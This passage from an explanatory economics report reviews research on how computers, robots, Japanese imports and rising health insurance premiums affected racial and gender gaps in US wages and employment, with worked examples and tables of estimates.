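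Dicandia then compared commuting zones, groups of counties that form one labor market. In the third of zones with the largest share of routine jobs in 1980, the wage gap narrowed only in the bottom 40 percent of the wage distribution, compared with the bottom 60 percent in the other zones. Changes in characteristics worked against this narrowing in the routine-heavy zones but contributed to it in the others. One would expect this pattern if computers were responsible, but the comparison does not adjust for other differences between the zones, such as competition from imports.

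Including benefits could change these results. Better-paid jobs come with more benefits per dollar of wages, so men who missed out on abstract jobs probably lost more in benefits than in wages, while Black men who moved from service to clerical work may have gained more in benefits.

The two models are compatible, and each better explains a different part of the wage distribution. Higher returns to abstract tasks mainly affect the upper half, where Dicandia also found that the gap widened. The changing mix of routine jobs helps explain why the gap in the lower half did not narrow further. The estimates can't be added, because both include some of the same changes in pay between occupations, and Dicandia gives no single figure for technology's share of the wage gap. Neither model covers women, many of whom did the clerical work that computers changed.

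### Competition from Japanese imports

Black men's median earnings rose from 52 percent of white men's in 1962 to 70 percent in 1976, then fell to 61 percent by 1984. Japanese imports' share of American spending on manufactured goods rose from 1.1 percent in 1975 to 3.5 percent in 1986, almost the same years as the decline. *Stalled Racial Progress and Japanese Trade in the 1970s and 1980s* (Batistich and Bond 2023) tests whether the imports caused the reversal by comparing commuting zones whose industries faced different levels of Japanese competition.

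Local industries could lose sales to imports because they were already failing. To separate that earlier decline from the effect of imports, Batistich and Bond predicted each zone's import exposure from its earlier mix of industries and from Japan's exports to six other rich countries. The 2019 version of the paper reports that each additional $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the share of Black men employed in manufacturing by 0.59 percentage points and widened the racial gap in men's median earnings by 0.036 log points.

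Total manufacturing employment did not fall as a result, because white men gained the jobs that Black men lost. Manufacturers responded to the competition by hiring engineers and better-educated production workers. Black men without a high school diploma lost the most, and college-educated white men gained. In 1970, 60 percent of Black manufacturing workers had no diploma, compared with 38 percent of white workers. Black workers did not live in more exposed places than white workers, and Batistich and Bond found little evidence that unions or prejudice explained the unequal losses.

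Batistich and Bond's published estimate, 78 to 96 percent of the relative decline in Black men's median earnings, comes from comparing the effects of imports in a highly exposed zone with those in a zone that had little exposure. Most places were less exposed than the first zone, so the estimate is not the share of the national decline that imports caused. The 2019 version used average exposure and attributed 34 to 44 percent of the decline from 1970 to 1990 to imports. That estimate was preliminary, but it suggests that trade was a major cause and that others, including technology, could also have contributed.

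Imports and task returns also explain somewhat different outcomes. Nearly all the Black men who lost manufacturing jobs to imports left the labor force. Median earnings include men without work, but Hurst and colleagues studied the wages only of men who worked full time for most of the year. Imports can thus explain much of the fall in earnings around 1980 even if returns to abstract tasks explain why the wages of employed Black men stopped catching up to those of white men. The timing also fits, since the surge in imports ended in the late 1980s while the price of abstract tasks kept rising.

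The regional evidence is harder to interpret. Among men with similar schooling, the racial wage gap narrowed by about 0.01 log points in the South between 1980 and 2018 and widened by about 0.07 elsewhere. Hurst and colleagues attribute this difference to a larger decline in discrimination in the South, where there had been more of it. But competition from Japanese imports was strongest in the Midwest and Northeast and weak in the South, so it could explain part of the difference.

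Trade and technology may not be separate causes either. A manufacturer facing foreign competition may buy new equipment sooner than it otherwise would, and then need more engineers and fewer workers without diplomas, so the lost jobs would be an effect of both trade and technology.

### How employers treat applicants for different jobs

Researchers use the models to infer employers' behavior from the jobs and wages of people already at work, but an experiment can observe part of that behavior directly. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new college graduates to 9,220 job advertisements across the United States in 2016 and 2017. A computer program randomly assigned each applicant's qualifications and a name that suggested their sex and race or ethnicity.

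Employers replied to about 15 percent of the applications. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men in management jobs and 1.7 points lower in office and administrative support. The two gaps differ less in proportion to callback rates. In management, Black men's rate was about 28 percent lower than white men's, while the gap in office support was about 17 percent of the average callback rate there. White women, Black women and Hispanic men also received significantly fewer replies than white men for management jobs.

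The gaps were widest in jobs that combine analytical and interpersonal tasks with little routine work. Braun and colleagues suggest that employers must rely on their own judgment to fill such jobs, whereas they can fill routine jobs using tests, certificates and other easily checked evidence.

They tested this idea with the randomly assigned qualifications. In jobs where employers could rely on checkable evidence, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and all other applicants by 4.1 percentage points, and programming and data analysis skills together narrowed it by 3.7 points. The original gap in these jobs was about 2 points, so either qualification was enough to close it, though the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that depended more on judgment, the same qualifications did not narrow the gap.

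These results qualify the conclusion that a gap in skills accounts for about half of the barrier to abstract work. Black graduates are less likely than white graduates with equally good résumés to hear back about jobs with many abstract tasks. If they start in other jobs, they have less chance to build the skills that abstract work requires, so discrimination in hiring may later look like a difference in skill.

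Dicandia's model also assumes that employers judge Black applicants less precisely, but in it employers know that the signal is imprecise and give it less weight. Braun and colleagues assume that employers don't fully adjust for this imprecision, and they note that full adjustment could weaken or reverse their prediction. Neither study measures precision directly.

In a résumé experiment at 108 large firms, Kline and colleagues (2022) found wider racial gaps in callbacks for jobs that involve customers. Hurst and colleagues cite this work as support for using contact tasks to gauge discrimination. But according to Braun and colleagues, the relationship between tasks and racial gaps was no longer statistically significant when Kline and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm. The firms that hire for customer service may discriminate more in all their hiring. Braun and colleagues can't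 rule out a similar explanation for their own results by job type, because most of the firms in their experiment advertised only one job.

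## Comparisons of workers and places by exposure to computers and robots

Job task records describe what people do at work but not when a machine arrived, so economists estimate a machine's effect by comparing places or groups of workers that were more and less exposed to it before it spread. Dial telephones eliminated many women's jobs as operators in the 1920s and 1930s, but younger women found other work. Personal computers may have raised women's pay relative to men's. Industrial robots reduced employment among both sexes, somewhat more among men.

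### How exposure comparisons work

Exposure is how much of a place's or group's work a technology could affect. For robots, researchers calculate a commuting zone's exposure from the industries it had before the robots came:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry).

Suppose carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A zone with 20 percent of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 2, and a zone with 5 percent has an exposure of 0.5. If the employment rate falls by 1 percentage point in the first zone and 0.4 points in the second, the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers is a drop of 0.4 points (0.6 ÷ 1.5).

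This is the effect of robots only if the two zones would otherwise have followed the same trend. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the zones followed similar trends in earlier decades. The design also assumes that nothing else affected the same industries at the same time. If imports closed car plants in those years, the 0.4 would include jobs lost to imports.

Even when both assumptions hold, the comparison measures only the difference between zones. If robots make cars cheaper everywhere, households in both zones gain, and the gain cancels out when researchers subtract one zone's result from the other's.

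### Telephone operators

The mechanization of telephone switching is an unusually clear case of automation because one type of machine replaced one occupation, city by city. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Each new subscriber could call every existing one, so the operators' work grew faster than the number of customers. AT&T, the dominant telephone company and the country's largest employer, began to replace operators with mechanical switches that let customers dial calls themselves. By 1940, these switches served more than half of the network.

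*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) studied 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch first, so the comparison adjusts for population. Other differences in timing were closer to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town 10 miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Among cities of similar size, young women's employment had followed similar trends in those that later switched and those that did not.

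The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, which eliminated about 2 percent of young women's jobs. Turnover was high, so the loss may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of some age groups.

To find out what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross linked their census records across decades. Women's names changed when they married, so they used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to make the links. They compared each operator with similar working women from her neighborhood. Ten years later, operators whose cities had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in other cities. Among women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, the difference was 12 to 14 points, and they were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still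 had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less.

Younger women did better. The table shows how the jobs of working women changed after a city switched, in percentage points.

| Share of working young women employed as | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
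| Beauty parlor workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Typists earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. The typical pay of the occupations held by women aged 16 to 20 therefore fell by about 2 percent, while it hardly changed for those held by women aged 21 to 25.

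The estimated change in young women's overall employment rate was also close to zero, at 0.03 percentage points. But the margin of error was about 0.8 points, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 percent of all young women, so the estimate can't rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of those jobs. The data on wages are weaker still, since they come from a single census and can't rule out a rise or fall of 10 percent.

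Feigenbaum and Gross think new demand for young women's labor made up for the lost jobs, since most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. But job losses outweighed new demand in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had left few employers hiring.

Telephone operators were almost all white and born in the United States, so the machines directly replaced few Black or immigrant women. Young white women's share of secretarial and restaurant jobs did not rise, so they don't seem to have pushed other workers out of those jobs.

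Group averages can miss losses like those of the operators. A comparison of women's average pay in 1930 and 1940 would combine displaced operators with younger women who had never worked at a switchboard, so it could show little change even though many of the older women had lost their careers. Operators made up about 2 percent of all employed women in the 1920s, close to cashiers' share of the whole workforce in 2017, according to an earlier version of the study (Feigenbaum and Gross 2020).

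### Computers and the gender wage gap

Women's pay rose fastest relative to men's in the 1980s, as the personal computer spread and the return to education increased. A higher return to skill usually hurts a lower-paid group, as it did Black men. But it could help women if they had an advantage in the skills that gained value, or if physical strength lost value.

In *Do Male-Female Wage Differentials Reflect Differences in the Return to Skill?*, Beaudry and Lewis (2014) compared US cities from 1980 to 2000. PC adoption narrowed the pay gap between men and women in cities where it raised the pay of educated workers relative to others. Their most credible estimates imply that PCs, by changing what employers pay for different skills, can explain most of the decline in the gender wage gap since 1980.

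Beaudry and Doms, in related work with Lewis, found that cities with plentiful, cheap skilled labor adopted PCs more aggressively, and that returns to skill then rose most in those cities. This pattern helps the design because a city's earlier supply of skilled workers predicts how many computers its employers will buy. It also creates a problem if such cities attracted ambitious women, or if women there were already gaining education and experience faster than women elsewhere.

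An invented example shows how much this could matter. Employers in city A add 60 PCs per 100 workers, and the gender gap narrows by 13 log points (0.13). In city B they add 40, and the gap narrows by 9 points. City A thus added 20 more PCs per 100 workers and its gap narrowed by 4 more points, or 0.2 points per extra PC. If employers nationally add 50 PCs per 100 workers and the gap narrows by 11 points, computers seem to explain 10 of the 11. Now suppose women's education rose more in city A, and this alone accounts for 2 points of the difference between the cities. That leaves 2 points for the 20 extra PCs, or 0.1 points each, and computers explain only 5 of the 11 points nationally.

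A rise in women's education that was equal in every city would not bias the comparison of cities. But national decompositions limit how much of the narrowing in the gender wage gap computers could explain. The effect that Beaudry and Lewis describe would mostly be in the unexplained part of these decompositions, because surveys don't measure strength or social skill. Kristal and colleagues find that this part accounts for about 49 percent of the narrowing.

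Experience explains some of that 49 percent, and Blau measured it more accurately than Kristal and colleagues did. If we use Blau's figure for experience, roughly a third of the narrowing is left for computers, a decline in discrimination and everything else combined. This is only a rough limit, because the studies cover different years and workers. Computers could explain most of the narrowing only if they also changed which jobs women held.

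Computers took over much of the clerical work that women had largely done. Women may well have left it for professional jobs, which would have raised their average pay. Employment of White women grew strongly in better-paid work, which is consistent with a move out of routine jobs, although ranking jobs by pay doesn't show what tasks they involved.

Leaving routine work does not always raise pay, as the case of the telephone operators shows. Pay rises only if better jobs are available and workers qualify for them. Education helps them qualify. When computers reduced an employer's need for typists, a woman with a degree could become an analyst, so the computer and the degree both contributed to her higher pay. Adding separate shares for technology and education would count part of that gain twice.

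### Robots, jobs and wages

The International Federation of Robotics counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works automatically, can be reprogrammed and can do several tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. American employers added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers use 38 percent of all robots.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020) applied the exposure formula to commuting zones, using data on 19 industries. An American industry might buy robots because it was already struggling, so the paper measured exposure using the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe, where adoption was further ahead. More exposed zones had shown no unusual trends in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990. The results also held when the car industry was excluded.

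In their model, robots affect employment in three ways. Robots replace people in some tasks, lower costs and so increase demand for the remaining work, and cause the industries that use them to grow at the expense of others. The first effect alone changes an industry's demand for labor by

−(share of tasks newly automated) ÷ (share of tasks workers still did).

If workers do 90 of every 100 tasks and robots take over 9 of those 90, demand for labor falls by 10 percent, before counting any gain from lower costs.

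The table gives the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers. Some of the figures come from a version of the study by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017). The local effects are relative to a zone with no exposure to robots.

| | Employment rate, percentage points | Wages, percent | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local effect, 2017 version | −0.37 | −0.73 | 6.2 |
| National effect, 2017 version | −0.34 | −0.50 | 5.6 |
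| National effect, 2017, counting only losses in the most exposed industries | −0.18 | −0.25 | 3 |
| Local effect, 2020 version | −0.39 | −0.77 | about 6 |
| National effect, 2020 version | −0.20 | −0.42 | 3.3 |

The national effects are smaller because people elsewhere can buy cheaper goods and, in the 2020 version, share in the income from capital. The comparison of zones can't measure these gains, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated them from their model. The local estimate hardly changed between the two versions, but the preferred national estimate for employment fell by two-fifths. The local losses are therefore much better established than the national ones, which depend on assumptions about trade, cost savings and how readily people work more or less when wages change.

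Other changes in the same industries could also bias the local estimates. Imports might have hurt both American and European manufacturers and led them to buy robots. This is less likely because robot adoption was only weakly related to imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and investment in information technology. But employers that install robots may also install monitoring systems or other digital equipment. According to the 2017 version, the estimates could reflect the combined effect of robots and other technology that came with them.

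Studies of other countries have found smaller losses. Dauth and colleagues found no significant effect on total employment in Germany, where growth in service jobs offset the decline in manufacturing. Graetz and Michaels also found no significant effect across 17 countries. In Germany, as with the telephone operators, employment shifted mostly because young people started in other industries, rather than because older workers switched.

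### Robot effects by sex and race

The 2017 version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper found that robots had broadly similar effects on American women and men but reduced men's employment more. The losses were largest in routine manual work, in assembly and among people without a college education. No occupation or education group gained enough jobs to offset these losses. Women lost work even though fewer of them had factory jobs, probably in part because laid-off factory workers spent less locally. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment also fell in retail and personal services.

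Robots can't have done much to close the gender wage gap. If men made up half of the workforce and the entire 0.42 percent fall in average wages had come from men's wages, men's wages would have fallen by about 0.8 percent. That is only 4 percent of women's relative gain between the early 1980s and 2012–2015.

Gray and colleagues found that Black and white workers did similar amounts of routine-manual work by 1980, so their average exposure to robots may have been similar too. They may still have lost unequally, since competition from Japanese imports had reduced Black men's factory employment but not white men's. If employers responded to robots as they had to imports, robots widened the racial gap among men, but a zone's average losses can't show whether this happened.

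### Task displacement by demographic group

Women and men live in the same commuting zones, so comparing zones is an indirect way to study the gender gap. Acemoglu and Restrepo later compared demographic groups defined by characteristics such as sex, education, age and race. Their measure covers automation in general, including robots, software and specialized machines.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”*, define a group's task displacement as

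sum over industries of (share of the group's earnings from the industry × the group's specialization in routine jobs there ÷ the industry average × percent decline in the industry's labor share).

An industry's labor share is the part of its value added that goes to workers. It falls when machines take over tasks, because more of the income then goes to the owners of the machines.

In this invented example, the labor share falls by 20 percent in manufacturing and 2 percent in services. Men and women have the same total earnings.

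| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings from manufacturing | 40% | 20% |
| Routine specialization in manufacturing (industry average = 1) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Share of earnings from services | 60% | 80% |
| Routine specialization in services (industry average = 1) | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Overall routine specialization | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Task displacement | 9.5% | 5.3% |

Women do more routine work than men in this example but lose fewer tasks, because automation was fastest in the industry where men earned more of their pay. So automation does not necessarily hurt the group with many routine jobs the most. If the real pattern was similar, automation narrowed the gender gap mainly by reducing men's pay, much as union decline did.

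Automation likewise widens a racial or ethnic pay gap if Black or Hispanic workers earn a larger share of their pay from routine jobs in fast-automating industries than white workers do. But if researchers measure exposure only by the jobs each group held at the start of the period, they miss later changes, including Black men's move into routine-intensive work.

The main article attributes 50 to 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to falling relative pay among groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries. This effect is much larger than in the robot estimates, partly because robots are only a small part of automation. The result also depends on treating a decline in the labor share as a sign of automation. Weaker unions or higher monopoly profits could also reduce the labor share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also use a measure limited to the part of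 the decline they can link to automation.

They separately measure how much each group depended on growing or shrinking industries, which helps distinguish a worker whose tasks went to a machine from one whose industry lost sales to imports. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that such comparisons can't easily separate the effects on people already in a job from the effects on those who would have entered it later. Group comparisons also share the main weakness of comparisons between zones, since any gain that reaches every group cancels out.

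### Injuries and health

Robots made some workers safer, a gain that pay data don't capture. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used federal injury records from 2005 to 2011, which cover about 80,000 workplaces a year. An increase in exposure of 1.34 robots per thousand workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year for every 100 full-time workers, and by 1.75 in manufacturing. They estimate that the robots added over those years saved $1.69 billion a year in injury costs.

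The injury figures are rates per worker, so they don't fall just because a factory employs fewer people. They could fall because robots made the same jobs safer, or because robots took over the most dangerous jobs and the people who did them left. Workers who left avoid injury but lose the wage. The records come mainly from larger workplaces in hazardous industries, so the reduction is probably smaller in the economy as a whole. They cover whole workplaces, so they can't show whether women or men, or workers of different races, gained more.

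Gihleb and colleagues found that the same increase in exposure raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5 percent and days of poor mental health by 14.9 percent in the same commuting zones, with no significant effect on suicide. These figures cover the local population, including people who had lost jobs or feared losing them, whereas the injury rates cover only people at work.

In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers over time and found that robots reduced disability by about 5 percent and physically demanding work by about 4 percent. They found no significant effect on mental health there, which they attribute to robots disrupting employment less.

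## Studies linking benefit costs, hiring and technology

The cost of benefits can influence whether an employer automates a job or contracts it out, because the employer does not have to provide health insurance for machines or a contractor's staff. Insurance costs an employer about as much for a low-paid worker as for a high-paid one, so rising premiums give employers the most reason to replace low-paid workers who have coverage. There is evidence that employers respond this way, but very little of it separates workers by sex or race.

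### Insurance as a flat charge per worker

A $6,000 premium adds 20 percent to the cost of employing a worker who earns $30,000 and 5 percent to the cost of employing one who earns $120,000. If the premium rises to $9,000, the total cost of the first worker rises by 8 percent, from $36,000 to $39,000, and that of the second by only 2 percent. If a machine that can do the first worker's job costs $38,000 a year, it becomes cheaper than the worker when the premium rises. So does a contractor that charges $38,000 and gives its staff no health plan.

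The employer could instead cut both workers' wages by $3,000, and the machine would still be too expensive. But that is a 10 percent cut for the first worker and 2.5 percent for the second. The minimum wage may prohibit the first worker's cut, or that worker may quit. Higher premiums can therefore lower low-paid workers' pay, reduce how many of them have jobs, or both.

*Why does the cost of employer-sponsored coverage keep rising?* reports that the cost of family coverage rose 314 percent between 1999 and 2023, more than three times as much as workers' earnings. An employer's share of the average family premium in 2026, about $20,800, equals 29 percent of annual pay for the median white man working full time and 44 percent for the median Hispanic woman.

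Employers are free to charge higher-paid staff more for the same plan, but few do. In *The Health Wedge and Labor Market Inequality*, Finkelstein, McQuillan and colleagues (2023) suggest several reasons. A higher charge would in effect cut the pay of the people firms compete hardest to keep, and raising their wages to make up for it would mean more tax. The managers who choose the plan would also have to pay more themselves.

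### The college wage premium under a payroll tax

Finkelstein and colleagues estimated how much the flat charge adds to the college wage premium, the percentage by which the average pay of workers with a bachelor's degree exceeds that of workers without one. They compared the present system with an imaginary one in which the same workers get the same insurance, but employers pay for it through a national payroll tax set at a fixed percentage of each worker's earnings.

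In the simplest version of their model, a worker produces a fixed amount *A* each year, and competition drives the employer's total cost up to *A*. If *τ* is the average premium per worker and *t* is the payroll tax rate, then

wage with a flat charge = *A* − *τ*

wage with a payroll tax = *A* ÷ (1 + *t*).

Full-time workers without a college degree earned an average of $50,179 in 2019, and those with a degree earned $96,304. The average health insurance premium, including the worker's share, was $11,764. Only about 66 percent of these workers had a plan through their own employer, so the average charge per worker was $7,758. Adding this to wages gives *A*, which is $57,937 for workers without a degree and $104,062 for those with one. A payroll tax of 11.07 percent would raise the same amount. Wages would then be about $52,160 without a degree and $93,690 with one, and the college wage premium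 would fall from 92 to 80 percent.

In the main version, each additional worker without a degree is less valuable to employers than the last, which limits the rise in pay. The college premium falls from 92 to 82 percent, a reduction of 11 percent. Workers without degrees earn about $1,700 (3 percent) more, and those with degrees earn about $2,200 less. Employment rises by 495,000 among workers without degrees and falls by 409,000 among those with degrees, so total employment hardly changes. The reduction in the college premium ranges from 10 to 13 percent under other assumptions about how easily employers can substitute one group for the other and how readily people take jobs when pay rises.

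The flat charge mattered much less in 1977, when the average health insurance premium was about $2,760 in 2019 dollars, or 6 percent of the average pay of workers without a college degree. By 2019 the share was almost 25 percent. The college wage premium rose by 45 percentage points over those years, and Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by 36 points if a payroll tax had paid for the insurance. If the United States had spent the same share of its economy on health care as Canada did in 2019, the college wage premium would have been about 5 percent lower, even with the flat charge.

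All these results come from a model rather than an observed change in financing. The model assumes that employers don't change the insurance they offer or shift work to part-time staff, contractors or other countries, although a flat charge encourages them to do so. It also assumes that every full-time worker is offered insurance, when 22 percent of those without degrees were not. Finkelstein and colleagues note that workers without degrees are concentrated in firms that don't offer insurance, which probably reduces the effect on their wages.

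The model also applies the same average charge to both groups, but 73 percent of workers with degrees had a plan through their own employer, compared with 60 percent of those without. If each group's wages reflected its own rate of coverage, the college premium in the simple version would fall by a little under 10 percent instead of 13.

Because many of the lowest-paid workers have no insurance from their employer, the flat charge may harm middle-wage workers most. Many clerical and production jobs come with a health plan but don't pay enough to make the premium a minor cost. These jobs are also the easiest for computers and robots to take over, so rising premiums may have sped up their automation. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the charge may have helped reduce middle-wage employment, but they can't test this with their model, which has only two groups of workers.

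They did calculate separate effects for women and men. Payroll-tax financing would raise wages most for women without degrees and lower them most for men with degrees, largely because women are paid less, since women and men with the same education are interchangeable in the model. The charge explains little of the fall in the employment rate of men without degrees, which dropped by 4.3 percentage points between 1977 and 2019. Payroll-tax financing would have reduced that drop by only 0.4 points.

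### Comparison with robots and trade

Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that the flat charge affects inequality about as much as robots, trade or the decline of unions. The table shows some of the estimates they compare.

| | Wages | Employment rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax instead of a flat charge | +3% (workers without degrees) | +0.52 (workers without degrees) |
| One more robot per thousand workers | −0.4% (all workers) | −0.4 (all workers, local effect) |
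| $1,000 more imports per worker | −0.7% (all workers) | −1.11 (workers without degrees) |

The comparison may overstate the importance of the flat charge, because it sets the replacement of an entire financing system against a modest increase in one kind of machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation of all kinds caused at least half of the change in the US wage structure since 1980. The flat charge accounts for about a fifth of the rise in the college wage premium. These shares can't be added, partly because they measure different things and partly because insurance premiums may have led employers to automate.

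### Insurers' losses and employers' hiring

In *How Do Health Insurance Costs Affect Firm Labor Composition and Technology Investment?*, Gao, Ge and colleagues studied how premiums affect hiring by using premium changes that came from insurers' losses. Simply comparing employers with high and low premiums would not show this effect, because a growing firm may choose an expensive plan to attract staff. High premiums and rising employment can therefore go together even if premiums discourage hiring.

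When an insurer pays out an unusually large share of its premiums in claims, it tends to raise prices for all its customers, including employers whose workers were no sicker than before. It may need the cash or expect high claims to continue. Federal rules also require insurers to pay rebates if they spend less than 85 percent of large employers' premiums on claims and certain other costs over three years, so after an expensive year they can raise prices more without owing rebates.

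Suppose two similar firms use different insurers, and one insurer has had heavy losses elsewhere. Premiums at the firm using that insurer rise by 3 percent more than at the other firm, and its employment ends up 0.9 percent lower. A 1 percent rise in premiums is then estimated to reduce employment by 0.3 percent.

Gao and colleagues matched employers' benefit filings to tax records for 2012 to 2019. The firms in their sample had an average of 270 workers. The sample leaves out firms with unionized staff and firms that pay claims themselves instead of buying insurance. The table gives the estimated effects of a 10 percent rise in premiums. The middle three rows compare a worker with a coworker whose past earnings were one standard deviation higher.

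| Outcome | Effect of 10 percent higher premiums |
|---|---|
| Number of employees | −1.7 to −3.0 percent |
| Number of people in the health plan | −7.6 to −7.7 percent |
| Lower-paid worker's chance of staying with the firm | −0.9 to −1.1 percentage points |
| Lower-paid worker's chance of being unemployed | +0.3 to +0.5 percentage points |
| Lower-paid worker's chance of working part time | +1.6 to +1.7 percentage points |
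| Technology budget per employee | +10 to +25 percent |

For the average firm, a 10 percent increase in premiums means about 5 to 8 fewer workers. The decline came from existing workers leaving, with no clear effect on new hires. Tax records don't show whether these workers quit or lost their jobs, and some may have quit because the firm made them pay more for insurance. But unemployment also rose, which suggests that many low-paid workers did not leave for something better. Unemployment here means having almost no earnings from any employer and no recorded contract work.

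The main threat to these results is that an insurer's losses might reflect worsening health at the firms it covers. Gao and colleagues found no sign of this. Losses did not predict higher claims at a firm but did predict higher premiums relative to claims. The employment effect was similar when the researchers used only the insurer's losses from states other than the employer's own.

Enrollment in the firms' health plans fell much faster than employment, so some workers who kept their jobs must have dropped their own coverage or their family's. A low-paid worker who keeps the job but gives up the plan earns the same wage but receives less in benefits. Higher premiums can therefore widen the gap in what employers spend on benefits even if wages do not change. The study found no significant effect on wage growth, but this result is hard to interpret because the wage data exclude workers' own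 insurance contributions.

The evidence that employers replaced workers with technology is weaker. Technology budgets rose, but the increase was significant only at the 10 percent level in the comparison with the strictest controls. The budgets cover computers and information technology in general, which could help higher-paid staff do more instead of replacing anyone.

Gao and colleagues conclude that firms lost a disproportionate number of "low-wage, routine workers," but their estimates support only the "low-wage" part. After they accounted for past earnings, workers in more manual occupations were more likely to leave, while an occupation's routine score made no significant difference. If machines were taking over the work, one would expect workers in routine occupations to leave at higher rates. Employers may have cut low-paid jobs mainly because of the cost of insurance, whether or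 not a computer could do the work.

These estimates also can't show what happens when premiums rise across the country. If only one firm's premiums go up, its workers can move to a competitor with a cheaper plan. Hospital mergers provide a broader test because they raise prices for many local employers at once. Equitable Growth's *Hospital consolidation and rising health care prices lead to job losses* reports that when mergers raised health care prices by 1 percent, employment at firms outside the health sector fell by about 0.4 percent and labor income per person in the county fell by 0.27 percent. Health care prices differ from premiums, but the result makes it less likely that the job losses Gao and colleagues found were only workers moving between local firms.

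### Premium growth and family earnings by race

Hager, Emanuel and Mozaffarian (2024), in *Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance Premium Cost Growth and Its Association With Earnings Inequality*, calculated how much of families' compensation went to health premiums from 1988 to 2019. They included only families with employer coverage. For each racial and ethnic group, they combined median family earnings with the national average premium for a family plan, counting both the employer's and the worker's share. They first reduced the premium by the tax a family would have owed if it had received the money as wages. Then

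premium share = premium after tax ÷ (median family earnings + premium after tax).

In 1988 the share was 5.8 percent for white families, 7.8 percent for Black families and 6.4 percent for Hispanic families. By 2019 it had more than doubled for white and Black families and tripled to nearly 20 percent for Hispanic families. The calculation uses the same pre-tax premium for every group, so the differences come from earnings and tax rates and don't show whether employers paid more for one group's insurance. Hispanic families averaged 3.9 people and white families 3.2, so the same premium covered more people in Hispanic families.

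Hager and colleagues then estimated what families would have earned if premiums had stayed at 5.5 percent of compensation, the 1988 share for the median family. Earnings would have been $8,774 higher in 2019 and $125,340 higher over the whole period. These figures assume that employers would have put the savings into wages. Earlier research partly supports this, including an estimate that workers paid for about two-thirds of premium growth through lower wages. But employers might have hired more people or kept some of the money. The 2019 plans also covered treatments that didn't exist in 1988.

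The published percentages are not all consistent. Hager and colleagues put the 1988 share for all families at 7.9 percent, higher than for any of the four groups they studied. Their estimate of lost earnings implies a 2019 share for all families of 13.4 percent, lower than for any group. The share for Asian families rose from 4.9 percent, the lowest in 1988, to 18.5 percent in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with Asian workers' high average pay. Black and Hispanic families earn less than white families, so premiums surely take a larger share of their compensation, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

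Employers' insurance contributions, averaged across the whole workforce, stopped rising as a share of compensation after 2005, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. This is compatible with the findings of Hager and colleagues, who studied only families with coverage and included the premiums that workers paid. Employers' average spending on all workers can level off while premiums rise, if fewer workers have coverage or workers pay more of the cost.

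### Premiums and raises in 2026

Some employers say they are giving smaller raises because of insurance costs. In a February survey described in the New York Fed's *Are Rising Employee Health Insurance Costs Dampening Wage Growth?* (2026), businesses in the New York City region said their insurance costs had risen by more than 13 percent on average. Those with higher costs had raised wages by an average of 3.8 percent over the past year, and said they would have raised them by about 4.7 percent if insurance costs had not gone up. For a worker who earns $50,000, the difference is about $450 a year.

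Smaller raises probably covered no more than half of the extra cost. Employers' health insurance spending equals about 14 percent of wages at the private-sector median, so a 13 percent increase would cost them about 1.8 percent of wages, twice the 0.9 percentage points they cut from raises. Some firms also raised prices, accepted lower profits, reduced coverage or made workers pay more of the premium.

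The effect on inequality depends on whose raises shrank, which the survey doesn't show. If every raise was 0.9 points smaller, a worker on $30,000 lost $270 and one on $120,000 lost $1,080, so the ratio between their wages did not change. If each lost the same number of dollars, the ratio grew. The answers are also employers' guesses about a hypothetical situation, and they come from one region.

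### Effects of trade and automation on benefits

Changes in trade and technology can also affect benefits directly. Tempesti (2020), in *Fringe Benefits and Chinese Import Competition*, used a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979, when they were aged 14 to 22. Among those who worked in manufacturing in 1996, greater exposure to Chinese imports reduced later wages and the total dollar value of benefits. More exposed workers were also less likely to participate in a traditional pension or to have paid vacation. Most other benefits also seemed to decline, but those estimates were imprecise.

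Benefits fell by a smaller percentage than wages did, even though low-paid jobs have fewer benefits per dollar of wages. The fixed cost of insurance may explain this. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and receives $15,000 in benefits, of which $8,000 is health insurance. If wages and the other benefits fall by 10 percent and the worker keeps the same health plan, total benefits fall by less than 5 percent. If the worker also loses the plan, total benefits fall by 58 percent. Across a group of such workers, average benefits fall by a smaller percentage than wages as long as fewer than one in ten lose their plan.

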